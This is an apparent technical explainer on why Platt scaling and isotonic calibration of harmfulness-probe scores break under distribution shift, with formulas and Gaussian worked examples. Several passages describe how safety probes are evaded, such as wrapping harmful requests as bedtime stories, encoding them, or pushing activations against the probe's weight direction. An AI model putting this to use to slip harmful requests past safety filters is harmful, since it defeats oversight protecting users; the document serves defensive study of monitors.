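# Why Platt scaling and isotonic calibration of harmfulness-probe scores fail under distribution shift

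## Harmfulness probes, calibration maps and distribution shift

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that takes a large language model's internal activations as input and scores a prompt or a reply as harmful or benign. AI companies and outside auditors like probes because they need little extra computation. The language model already computes the activations, and the probe adds little more than a weighted sum. This sum, the raw score, has an arbitrary scale. To turn it into a probability of harm, practitioners fit a second function, called a calibration map, on labelled examples. The two standard maps are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Practitioners then usually apply the map to new inputs without refitting it. Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the examples used to fit the probe and its map (the source data) and later inputs (the target data). For a safety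 filter, shift is almost certain because attackers look for prompts that the filter's builders never collected.

The probability is worth the extra step because an operator can use it directly to decide whether to refuse a request. Suppose letting a harmful request through is 19 times as bad for an operator as refusing a harmless one. Then the operator should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A raw score can't be used this way because it only ranks inputs from less to more suspicious.

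*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separately measures three ways distribution shift can cause a probe to fail. The probe may stop scoring harmful inputs above benign ones. The ranking may survive, but a score of 0.8 may no longer mean that 80% of such inputs are harmful. A threshold chosen on source data may also miss more attacks, or block more innocent users, than it did on that data. An operator cannot tell which of these has happened from accuracy at a single fixed threshold.

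### From activations to a raw score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer every token has a vector of several thousand numbers. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, builds a typical probe on these vectors. He runs 450 labelled prompts through a model, takes the vectors after one chosen layer and averages them over the last 8 tokens of each prompt. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, every prompt thereby becomes a list x of 4,096 numbers. He then rescales every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training prompts, which stops coordinates with a naturally wide range from drowning out the others. A logistic regression then fits one weight per coordinate and an offset, and the probe's score is

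s = w·x + b.

The score s changes only when the activation moves along w, so even a large move in a perpendicular direction leaves it unchanged. Logistic regression converts s to a number p between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Inverting the sigmoid shows that s is the logit of p, ln(p/(1 − p)).

Probe designs vary. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses only the last token's activations and does not standardise them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) joins the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and computes a score at every token as the model generates its reply.

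σ(s) lies between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability, and reading it as one is more justified for logistic regression than for most classifiers. Logistic regression is trained to minimise the log loss, which is −ln p for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a benign one, and the average log loss is lowest when p equals the true frequency of harm. According to *Probability calibration*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn, the output is well calibrated only when the true log-odds of harm are linear in the inputs and the penalty on large weights is neither too strong nor too weak.

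Probes have trouble meeting these conditions. The probe in Tsatsos has 4,096 weights and was trained on 450 prompts. With more weights than prompts, some flat boundary almost always separates the two classes perfectly. The optimiser can then lower the loss by doubling every weight, which pushes each training probability nearer to 0 or 1. Only the penalty on large weights stops this growth, so whether a clear-cut prompt gets 0.95 or 0.9999 depends largely on the penalty's strength, which here is the software's default setting. The mix of training prompts also affects the probabilities. Logistic regression without a penalty makes the average probability on its training data equal the share of harmful examples there. In this training set, 200 of the 450 prompts (44%) are unsafe, a share that hardly any chat service has in its traffic.

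Anthropic deliberately departs from standard probe training because its labels describe whole exchanges, but the score has to be usable at every token. The same innocent opening can lead to a harmful or a harmless exchange, and ordinary log loss would pull the score for that opening towards 0.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore averages the logits over 16 tokens and weights the loss at each position by the exponential of the averaged logit, so that low-scoring positions contribute little to the loss. This makes the probe a better filter, but the training no longer targets the frequency of harm, so the sigmoid output should not be read as an estimate of that frequency.

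### Platt scaling

A stated probability q is calibrated when 80% of the inputs that receive q = 0.8 are harmful, and likewise for every other value:

P(harmful | q = p) = p, for all p.

The P in this formula is defined over a particular population of inputs. A map can satisfy the condition for one population and violate it for another, which is why calibration can fail under distribution shift.

Fitting a calibration map requires labelled examples outside the probe's training data. A classifier performs better on its training data than on new data, according to scikit-learn, so a map fitted on the training data would produce probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

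John Platt devised his method for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a signed score relative to a boundary and carries no probabilistic meaning. Platt scaling leaves the classifier alone and fits

q = σ(a·s + b),

where b is the map's own offset, separate from the probe's. In Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, the same curve appears as 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)), so their A and B are −a and −b. The two parameters minimise

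F = −Σ [tᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)].

With targets tᵢ of exactly 1 for harmful and 0 for benign examples, this would be plain maximum likelihood. Platt softened the targets:

t = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for harmful examples, and t = 1/(N₋ + 2) for benign ones,

where N₊ and N₋ count the harmful and benign examples in the calibration set. With 50 harmful and 950 benign examples the targets are about 0.981 and 0.001. The softening matters most when the scores separate the two classes completely. Plain maximum likelihood would then send a to infinity, and the map would jump from 0 to 1 at some point in the gap. Targets strictly between 0 and 1 make infinite confidence infinitely costly, and Lin and colleagues use this to prove that a finite best solution exists. They also prove that F is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a merely local minimum. (Platt's own pseudo-code, they found, did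 not compute F correctly.)

At the minimum, Σ(tᵢ − qᵢ) = 0, so the average predicted probability equals the average target. That average is almost exactly the share of harmful examples in the calibration set, which is 5% in the example above. The fitted offset b therefore depends on the prevalence of harmful examples in the source data.

A sigmoid is exactly the right shape when the raw scores within each class follow a normal distribution and the two distributions have the same variance. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean scores of harmful and benign inputs, v for the shared variance and π for prevalence. Bayes' rule gives

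ln [P(harmful | s)/P(benign | s)] = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/v)·s + ln(π/(1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2v),

a straight line in s. Its slope is Platt's a and everything after the first term is Platt's b. When the variances differ the line becomes a curve and two parameters no longer suffice, a problem that scikit-learn associates with highly imbalanced data. Harmful prompts are usually the rare class, so probes are exposed to it.

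### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, q = σ(s/T), is Platt scaling without the offset, with a = 1/T and b = 0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized it as a way to correct overconfident neural networks with little compute. A temperature T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away from 0.5.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a single temperature T minimizes the log loss as long as the classifier gets at least one calibration example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the best T is zero and every output becomes 0 or 1. On a small calibration set, the classifier may get every example right by luck, and the fitted map will still output only 0 or 1. Their simplest remedy is to require T to be at least 1.

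Since σ(0) = 0.5 whatever T is, temperature scaling never moves an input across the 0.5 line. A filter that blocks above 0.5 therefore blocks the same prompts before and after scaling, as *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection detectors, confirms. Temperature scaling also has no offset, which can even make calibration impossible. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that if a language model's stated confidences all exceed one half but the model is right less than half the time, no temperature can close the gap. Similarly, if a probe gives every input a positive raw score and fewer than half the inputs are harmful, dividing the scores by T leaves all the probabilities above one half, while Platt scaling can lower them through its offset b.

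### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling commits itself to one family of curves. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It minimises the squared error

Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ)², subject to qᵢ ≤ qⱼ whenever sᵢ ≤ sⱼ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a benign one. The usual solver is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. In the version on lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group at the University of Munich, the calibration examples are in order of score, lowest first. Each example starts as a block of its own, with its label as the block's value. Working upwards, the algorithm compares neighbouring blocks. Where the lower block has the larger value, the order is wrong, and the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block their average, weighted by size. That average may now be smaller than the value of the block before, so the algorithm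 looks back and goes on merging until the order holds.

Suppose six examples, sorted by score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the third and fourth are out of order, because 1 precedes 0, so isotonic regression merges them into a block with their average value, 0.5. That value lies between the 0 before it and the 1 after it, so the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. If the labels were 0, 1, 1, 0 instead, the last two would merge to 0.5. The 1 before them would then be too high, so the last three examples would all merge to 2/3.

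The result is a step function. For a new score between two calibration scores, an implementation either keeps the value of the step or interpolates. Beyond the last example, it normally repeats the final value. In the six-example map, every score above the fifth example therefore gets a probability of exactly 1, based on only two harmful prompts.

Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling because it adds a step wherever the labels permit one, and each step's value is an average over the few examples in it. Platt's curve always has two parameters. If a step holds 10 examples and the true rate of harm is 50%, the standard error of its value is about 16 percentage points. The older advice, which scikit-learn takes from 2005 work by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana, is that isotonic regression performs as well as Platt scaling or better once the calibration set has more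 than about 1,000 examples, but tends to overfit below that. *Getting More Out of Small Data Sets* adds that reusing the training data for calibration biases the result, so calibration needs examples beyond the training set. For harmfulness probes, 1,000 is probably too low, because at a prevalence of 1% a calibration set of that size holds only about ten harmful prompts, and all the upper steps of the fitted curve depend on them.

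### Measuring ranking

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. On a test set it is a count over all harmful–benign pairs:

AUROC = (1/(N₊N₋)) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½·1(sᵢ = sⱼ)],

where i runs over harmful inputs, j runs over benign ones and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half, the convention that Luo and colleagues follow as well. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5.

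A strictly increasing calibration map g does not change this number, because g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ, and g(sᵢ) = g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ = sⱼ, so every term of the sum keeps its value. Platt scaling with a positive a and temperature scaling are both maps of this kind. Shen proves a matching result for thresholds, that any set of inputs selected by a threshold on the calibrated scale can also be selected by a threshold on the raw scale. Platt scaling therefore makes the scores interpretable but gives an operator no new way to tell attacks from ordinary requests. If a shift has ruined the ranking, no strictly increasing map can restore it.

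Isotonic regression differs slightly because its steps create ties, which can change AUROC. In the six-example set, the raw scores put the harmful input above the benign one in 8 of the 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.889. Calibration turns the one misordered pair into a tie, which counts as half a pair, so AUROC rises to 0.944. The ROC curve plots the share of harmful inputs that a filter catches against the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) shows that pool-adjacent-violators calibration is equivalent to taking the convex hull of this curve, which fills in its dents. AUROC therefore cannot fall on the calibration data. It can fall on new data, because a step sometimes ties a pair that the raw scores had in the right order.

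### Measuring probability

A probe that outputs 0.01 for every input is perfectly calibrated wherever 1% of inputs are harmful, but it is useless for telling harmful inputs from harmless ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. Calibration therefore has to be measured separately from discrimination, and each of the usual calibration measures misses some errors.

Expected calibration error sorts predictions into M bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

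ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n)·|ȳₘ − q̄ₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of inputs in bin m, ȳₘ the share of them that are harmful and q̄ₘ their mean stated probability. The version in Guo and colleagues differs in one respect. It compares a classifier's confidence in its predicted class, whichever class that is, with its accuracy, and the difference can be large. Imagine that half of all inputs get a probability of 0.2 and prove harmful 30% of the time, while the other half get 0.8 and prove harmful 90% of the time. The probe understates harm by ten points everywhere, and ECE on the probability of harm is 0.1. Measured by confidence, the first half has confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.7, the second half has confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.9, both fall into the same bin, and the error comes out as zero. For a harmfulness probe the first version is the one to use. Even then a low ECE is limited comfort. *Confidently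 Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, passes on the objection that ECE is insensitive to where in the score range the errors sit, and a filter cares mostly about the range near its cut-off.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome,

Brier = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)².

The Brier score doesn't require choosing bins, but it measures both calibration and how well a model separates the classes. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a model can therefore have a lower Brier score than another despite being worse calibrated, if it separates the classes better.

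The calibration slope and intercept show the direction of an error as well as its size. One regresses the outcomes on the logit of the stated probability,

ln [P(harmful)/P(benign)] = α + β·ln(q/(1 − q)),

and hopes for a slope β of 1 and an intercept α of 0. The statistician David Cox introduced the idea in 1958, and Mattei and Loureiro consider his slope to be the first use of temperature scaling. A slope below 1 means overconfidence. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, inputs with a stated 95% are harmful about 81% of the time, and inputs with a stated 5% about 19% of the time. A slope of zero means that the score has stopped carrying information about harm, and a negative slope means that the ranking has turned over.

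### Measuring thresholds

A filter must either block an input or let it through, so the operator needs a threshold. Operators commonly pick the one that wrongly flags a set share of benign source prompts, say 1%. Threshold transfer concerns whether the false-positive rate and the share of attacks caught stay the same on target data. Some researchers combine the two kinds of error into one number, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful and recall R is the share of harmful inputs that are flagged.

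"Calibration" can refer to a classifier's decision threshold as well as to fitted probabilities. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, uses "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate when benign traffic changes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a classifier "calibrated" to a refusal rate of 0.1% is one whose threshold produces that rate on a reference set of chats. Neither usage implies that anyone has fitted a probability, since a threshold set this way can work on raw scores alone.

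### Test sets made only of attacks

Jailbreak collections consist of attacks, and it is tempting to run a calibrated probe on one and report how badly its calibration has suffered. The resulting numbers do not mean what they appear to mean. AUROC has no value at all on such a set, because N₋ is zero and there are no pairs to count. The slope and intercept have no finite estimate, since every outcome is the same. ECE does produce a number. But every ȳₘ equals 1, so each gap is 1 − q̄ₘ and the weighted sum collapses to

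ECE = 1 − (mean stated probability).

On an attack-only set, a map that outputs 1 for every input has zero calibration error. Raising Platt's b therefore looks like an improvement on this set, no matter how many ordinary users it would block. A well-calibrated map also looks bad here. Suppose that in mixed traffic, exactly 70% of the inputs to which the map assigns 0.7 are harmful. If only the harmful ones are kept, the same map shows an error of 0.3, though neither the map nor the traffic has changed. An attack-only set can legitimately be used to measure recall at a fixed threshold.

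The solution is to add benign prompts, which should resemble the attacks in form. If the attacks are requests in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, the benign set needs harmless requests in base64 too. Otherwise a detector can do well by recognising the encoding without learning anything about harm, so Luo and colleagues apply every transformation to both classes. The proportion of harmful prompts matters as well. An ECE from a test set that is half harmful can be a poor guide to a service where 1% of requests are.

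### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but each input's chance of being harmful stays the same. For example, if a chat assistant built for programmers becomes popular with nurses, questions about drug doses might replace questions about Python, but any given question would be as likely to be harmful as before.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, suppose a popular video dares viewers to trick the assistant, and the harmful share of requests rises from 1% to 5%. This is label shift if the viewers try the same kinds of harmful request as before and the harmless requests don't change.

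A new attack family changes what harmful inputs look like. For example, users discover that the assistant will explain something dangerous if they ask for it as a bedtime story. Prevalence may not change, but the harmful class now contains texts that the source data lacked, so this is not label shift. It can count as covariate shift, because the story is as harmful as it would have been a year earlier. A calibration map can still fail, because its only input is the score. If the disguise lowers the scores of harmful prompts, a prompt with a given score is more likely to be harmful than it used to be.

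The distribution of benign prompts can shift without any attacker. At exam time, students paste in biology questions about toxins and pathogens, and a fixed threshold flags more of them than it did in July. *Beyond AUROC* describes a similar problem that starts before launch, when developers set thresholds on curated instruction datasets even though real users write differently.

Sometimes the meaning of the labels changes. For example, a provider may tighten its rules so that lock-picking instructions it used to accept now count as harmful. The texts and their scores stay the same, but some of the correct labels change.

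A provider can also replace the language model that the probe reads. The same prompt then produces different activations and a different score. In the models that Tsatsos compared, further training had rotated the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees.

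## Theory: when a frozen calibration map stays valid

A frozen calibration map depends only on the raw score, so it gives all inputs with the same score the same probability. If the map was right on source data, it is right on target data exactly when

P_target(harmful | s) = P_source(harmful | s)

at every score s that target inputs receive. Topics, languages and even the distribution of the scores can change without harm to the map, as long as this equality holds. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, study language models that grade other models' answers, and they conclude that a gap in accuracy between two datasets cannot certify how a map will transfer, because it leaves this conditional frequency open. Some target scores may also lie beyond all the source scores. The source data then contain no frequency to compare with, and the map extrapolates.

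### One score, many kinds of input

A frozen calibration map often fails under covariate shift, even though each input's probability of being harmful stays the same. Inputs with different probabilities can receive the same score, so a change in their mix can change the fraction that is harmful at that score.

Suppose that of every 100 source inputs with a given raw score, 99 are harmless questions and one is a harmful request wrapped in a bedtime story. A well-calibrated map assigns this score a 1% probability of harm. Then the trick spreads, and wrapped requests make up 30 of every 100 target inputs with the same score. The correct probability is now 30%, although no text has changed its label. The frozen map still outputs 1%, so an operator who refuses above 5% lets all of these requests through.

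The size of the error has a simple formula. Let Q(x) be the chance that input x is harmful, and let r(x) say how many times as common x has become among the inputs with score s. Then

P_target(harmful | s) − P_source(harmful | s) = Cov_source(r, Q | s).

In the example, r is 30 for the wrapped requests and about 0.7 for the harmless questions. The covariance is 0.29, which accounts for the entire difference between 1% and 30%. A covariate shift therefore makes a calibration map inaccurate only if the inputs that became more common at a score are more or less harmful than the others at that score.

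Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that under covariate shift P(harmful | s) stays the same if and only if the average of Q over the inputs with score s stays the same. They also give an example of a large shift that leaves the calibration map valid. The input is a single number x, centred on −0.5 in the source data and on +0.5 in the target data. The score is 1 − 0.25x² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. The inputs x = 1 and x = −1 then share the score 0.75, and each has a true probability of 0.5. The target data contain more of the first and fewer of the second, but their average true probability is still 0.5, so a map that sends 0.75 to 0.5 stays correct. Similarly, a chat service's map would stay valid after it gained many Spanish speakers if its probe gave translations of the same request the same score.

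How much a covariate shift can affect calibration depends on how much Q varies among inputs with the same score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate this variation as the grouping loss, which for squared error is the variance of Q at each score, averaged over scores. In their example, a cancer test gives a group of patients a probability of 0.6. Sixty per cent of the group have cancer, so the test is calibrated, but one subgroup may consist entirely of cancer patients and another may contain only 20%. If the grouping loss is zero, all inputs with the same score have the same Q, so no covariate shift can invalidate the map. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) likewise notes that, in a synthetic example, a classifier able to learn the true relationship would be calibrated on both source and target.

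But a low grouping loss on source data is only weak evidence that the loss will stay low after a shift. In the bedtime-story example, the variance at that score rises from 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, before the trick spreads to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 afterwards. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, which had little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs but a substantial one on paintings, toys and origami of the same objects. Isotonic recalibration did not remove this loss, because no function of the score can separate two inputs that share a score.

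### A Gaussian example

With normally distributed scores one can calculate all three kinds of failure exactly. Let benign scores follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, let harmful scores follow N(3, 1), and let the two classes be equally common. Bayes' rule gives a true logit of

3s − 4.5.

Platt scaling with plenty of source data finds a = 3 and b = −4.5, and the map is perfect there. Now attackers move to a new attack family whose scores follow N(1.5, 1). Benign traffic and prevalence stay as they were. The true logit becomes

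1.5s − 1.125.

The ranking degrades least. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means d apart, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. It falls from 0.983 to 0.856, which many people would still consider decent for a detector.

The threshold performs much worse. The frozen map gives 0.5 at s = 1.5, and a filter that blocks above 0.5 catches 93% of the old attacks but only 50% of the new ones. It wrongly blocks 6.7% of benign inputs both before and after the shift, so an operator who watches only complaints from ordinary users would not notice the drop in detection.

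The frozen logit is L = 3s − 4.5 and the true logit is 0.5L + 1.125, so the calibration slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 1.125. At a score of 0, the frozen map gives 1.1%, but 24.5% of such inputs are harmful. Both curves give 90% at s = 2.25. Below that score the frozen map understates the probability of harm, often badly, and above it the map slightly overstates it. The operator who refuses above 5% would start refusing at a score of about 0.52, where the true rate of harm on the new traffic is 41%.

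Temperature scaling alone would not fix this. Dividing the frozen logit by 2 restores the slope but leaves the intercept at 1.125, so inputs assigned a 50% probability of harm would still be harmful 75% of the time.

Comparing the map's mean output with the prevalence of harmful inputs in a labeled random sample of the new traffic also reveals the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is at least the difference between these two quantities. On the new traffic, the frozen map's mean output is about 30%, while half the inputs are harmful, so its calibration error is at least 0.20. The bound is almost exact here because the map errs in the same direction for most inputs. If the map's overestimates at some scores cancel its underestimates at others, the bound can be zero even when the map is badly calibrated.

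Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, explain the same kind of failure through the loss function. Correctly classified examples add almost nothing to the log loss and misclassified ones add a lot, so the best map depends on the ratio of wrong to right predictions in the calibration set. In the Gaussian example, this ratio at a cut-off of 0.5 rises from 0.07 on source data to 0.40 on the new traffic. A map fitted to easy data, where fewer predictions are wrong, is too confident for hard data. The ratio is a useful rule of thumb but weaker than the condition on P(harmful | s), since two datasets with the same ratio can have errors at different scores and so need different maps.

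A new attack family can score closer to benign inputs if it differs from them in a new direction. Suppose the benign and harmful activations form round Gaussian clouds of equal size, and the line between their centres makes an angle θ with the probe's weight vector w. The distance between their mean scores is then cos θ times what it would be at θ = 0, so an angle of 60 degrees halves it, as in the example. Tsatsos derives this relation for probes moved to a retrained model, but it applies equally to such attacks.

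Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, obtain a formula for Platt's slope itself. They assume Gaussian inputs whose chance of being positive depends on a single true direction through a normal curve, which a logistic curve closely resembles. For a given spread of scores, the correct slope is proportional to

cos θ / √(1 + c² sin² θ),

where θ is now the angle between the probe's weights and the true direction, and c measures how sharply the chance of being positive rises along that direction. The part of the signal that lies perpendicular to w is invisible to the probe and acts like noise, and more noise calls for less confident probabilities. With the value of c from their simulation, about 1.9, a probe that is 30 degrees off needs 63% of the slope of a perfectly aligned one, and a probe that is 60 degrees off needs 26%. At 90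 degrees the slope is zero, and the correct map gives every input the average rate. Li and Sur have no distribution shift in their model. Their angle comes from training on too few examples for the number of weights, which is also the position of a probe with 4,096 weights and 450 prompts. But if the relevant direction in target data lies further from w than it did in source data, the same formula makes the frozen slope too steep.

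Real traffic would mix old and new attacks, so the true logit would no longer be a straight line. If half the harmful inputs follow N(3, 1) and half follow N(1.5, 1), the logit's slope rises from about 1.5 at low scores to about 3 at high scores. Platt scaling could not fit this curve exactly even if it were refit on labeled target data.

### Label shift

If nothing changes except prevalence, from π_source to π_target, Bayes' rule adds the same constant to the true logit at every score:

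ln(π_target/(1 − π_target)) − ln(π_source/(1 − π_source)).

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the harmful ones come from the old attack family. The constant is then ln(1/999), or −6.9. The frozen map gives a score of 3 a logit of 4.5, or a 99% probability of harm. The true logit is now 4.5 − 6.9 = −2.4, or 8%. A score of 3 is 90 times as likely for a harmful input as for a benign one, but benign inputs are 999 times as common, so about 11 benign inputs get this score for every harmful one, which again gives 8%.

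The scores rank requests as well as before. Recall and the false-positive rate at any fixed cut-off are also unchanged, because each depends on only one class. But precision falls sharply. Among a million requests, a cut-off of 1.5 catches 933 of the 1,000 harmful ones and also flags about 66,700 harmless ones, so only about 1.4% of flagged requests are harmful.

| | Source data | New attack family | Old family, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
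|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.983 |
| Recall at a score of 1.5 | 93% | 50% | 93% |
| Benign inputs flagged at 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Calibration slope of the frozen map | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 1.1 | −6.9 |
| True rate of harm at a score of 0 | 1.1% | 24.5% | 0.001% |
| True rate of harm at a score of 3 | 98.9% | 96.7% | 8.3% |

A fixed score threshold keeps its error rates, but the operator's policy goes wrong because it depends on the probability. An operator who refuses requests with more than a 5% probability of being harmful would, with the frozen map, refuse everything scoring above 0.52, including 30% of all harmless requests. At the new prevalence, a 5% probability corresponds to a score of 2.82. Moving the cut-off there lowers wrongful refusals to 0.24% of harmless requests and recall to 57%, which is the trade-off implied by how the operator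 weighs the two errors.

A probe that has learned every input's true chance of harm stays calibrated under covariate shift but not under label shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows this with a toy example in which the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on source data, needs a correction on target data. The correction is the constant above, which is easy to apply when the new prevalence is known, but it does not fix a changed slope. In the Gaussian example, the frozen map understates the odds of harm at a score of 0 by a factor of 29 for the new attack family. A change in prevalence multiplies the true odds by the same number that the correction applies to the map's odds, so the factor remains 29.

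### Platt scaling and isotonic regression at the ends of the scale

On source data, isotonic regression has a stronger theoretical guarantee than Platt scaling. In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) prove the first bound on its calibration error that makes no assumption about how scores and labels are distributed. With n examples, the fitted map has at most about 0.88·n^(2/3) different steps, or 88 for n = 1,000, so the steps cannot all contain very few examples. From this they derive a bound on ECE that shrinks roughly like n^(−1/6), which means that halving it takes about 64 times as many examples. Platt scaling has no comparable guarantee because it gives every score a different output. Rossellini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ECE cannot be controlled for such maps without assumptions about the distribution, even with unlimited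 data. Platt scaling can still do better at the usual sample sizes. Li and Sur calibrated linear classifiers on features from three pretrained networks, with simulated labels and 500 calibration examples, and Platt scaling had lower ECE than isotonic regression on all three.

The isotonic guarantee holds only for new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Under shift, the Platt and isotonic maps behave similarly in the middle of the score range but differ at the ends. In the Gaussian example, both maps approximate the source curve in the middle of the range, and both are wrong there by about the same amount on the new attacks.

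Platt scaling extrapolates linearly in logits. At a score of −3 it gives a probability of about 1 in 700,000, while the true rate for the new family is 1 in 280. The estimate is about 2,500 times too low, but it is still positive, and lower scores still get lower probabilities.

Isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly 0 to any score below the lowest harmful score in the calibration set, because all the calibration examples in that range are benign. With 200 harmful calibration examples from N(3, 1), the lowest score is typically around 0.25. About a tenth of the new attack family scores below that. If harmful and benign inputs are equally common, 15% of the inputs assigned zero are then harmful. More calibration data from the old family reduces this error only slowly. With ten times as many harmful examples, the lowest score would fall to about −0.4, and nearly 3% of the new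 attacks would still be assigned zero.

Wrongly assigning a probability of zero is worse than assigning a small positive one. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) note in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that a single misclassified test input with a predicted probability of 0 or 1 makes the log loss infinite. A later prevalence correction also cannot change a zero, because it multiplies the odds, which are zero.

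The isotonic map has the opposite problem at the top end, where label shift alone is enough to expose it. The map gives exactly 1 for any score above the highest benign calibration score, which is typically about 2.75 with 200 benign examples. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, only one in six inputs above that score is harmful, even with the old attack family, and the correction again leaves the output at 1. Platt scaling with the same correction would give the right probability.

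Berta and colleagues smooth the average in each step by adding a small count to both classes, which keeps every output strictly between 0 and 1 and so removes the infinite losses. Smoothing doesn't make the end values right for a new attack family, because the added count reflects the size of the calibration set, not the new attacks.

The flat steps cause a further problem under covariate shift. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that merging scores into bins increases the grouping loss by the variance of the calibrated probabilities inside each bin. An isotonic step pools all the inputs in an interval of scores, so a change in where inputs fall within the interval can make the step's value wrong even if P(harmful | s) is unchanged at every score. This could happen if attackers learn to keep their requests' scores near the lower edge of a step.

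### Scores far from the training data

A linear score does not account for how far an input lies from the training data. As we scale an activation x by a growing factor α, the score αw·x + b approaches plus or minus infinity unless w·x is zero. Its sigmoid then approaches 1 or 0, so the probe becomes most confident far from the training data, where the least evidence supports its predictions.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a large class of neural networks can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network, which sets negative values to zero between its layers, divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. Any straight line outward from the origin eventually stays in one region,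 where the network's outputs change linearly along the line. Under a mild condition, the network's confidence in one class approaches 100% along almost every such line. A linear probe is the simplest case, with a single region.

Dividing the scores by a temperature only makes the effect appear farther from the training data, and Hein and colleagues conclude that no processing of the network's final scores can prevent it. Two remedies change the classifier itself. Hein and colleagues describe a network of radial basis functions, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, so its probabilities approach an even split between the classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds a class whose probability dominates far from the data.

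The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues concede that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded, and a language model's activations are bounded in practice too. But in 4,096 dimensions a score can become extreme without any coordinate doing so. Suppose that a probe's weights all have the same size and that its standardised coordinates vary independently. If every coordinate shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 6.4 of its own standard deviations. If the shifts have random signs instead, the score typically moves by only 0.1 standard deviations. New kinds of text can therefore leave the scores almost unchanged or move them far outside the source range, depending on how the change lines up with w. Attackers who search for prompts that lower the score are in effect searching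 for changes that point against w.

### Rankings that no increasing map can repair

So far, the new attacks have still scored higher than benign inputs on average. If they instead have the same score distribution as benign inputs, P(harmful | s) equals the prevalence at every score, so the only calibrated map is a constant. Refitting would correct the false confidence, but the filter would have no basis for blocking one input and passing another.

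A worse shift reverses the score's ordering. Suppose the new attacks score N(−1, 1), below benign inputs at N(0, 1), perhaps because the probe learned to associate harm with plain wording and the attacks are in code. The true logit is then −s − 0.5, so a higher score means less danger, and a non-decreasing map can do no better than a constant. Berta and colleagues' main theorem for two classes, which links isotonic regression to the convex hull of the ROC curve, leads to the same limit. For a reversed score, the ROC curve lies below the diagonal, so its hull is the diagonal itself and AUROC after refitting is 0.5.

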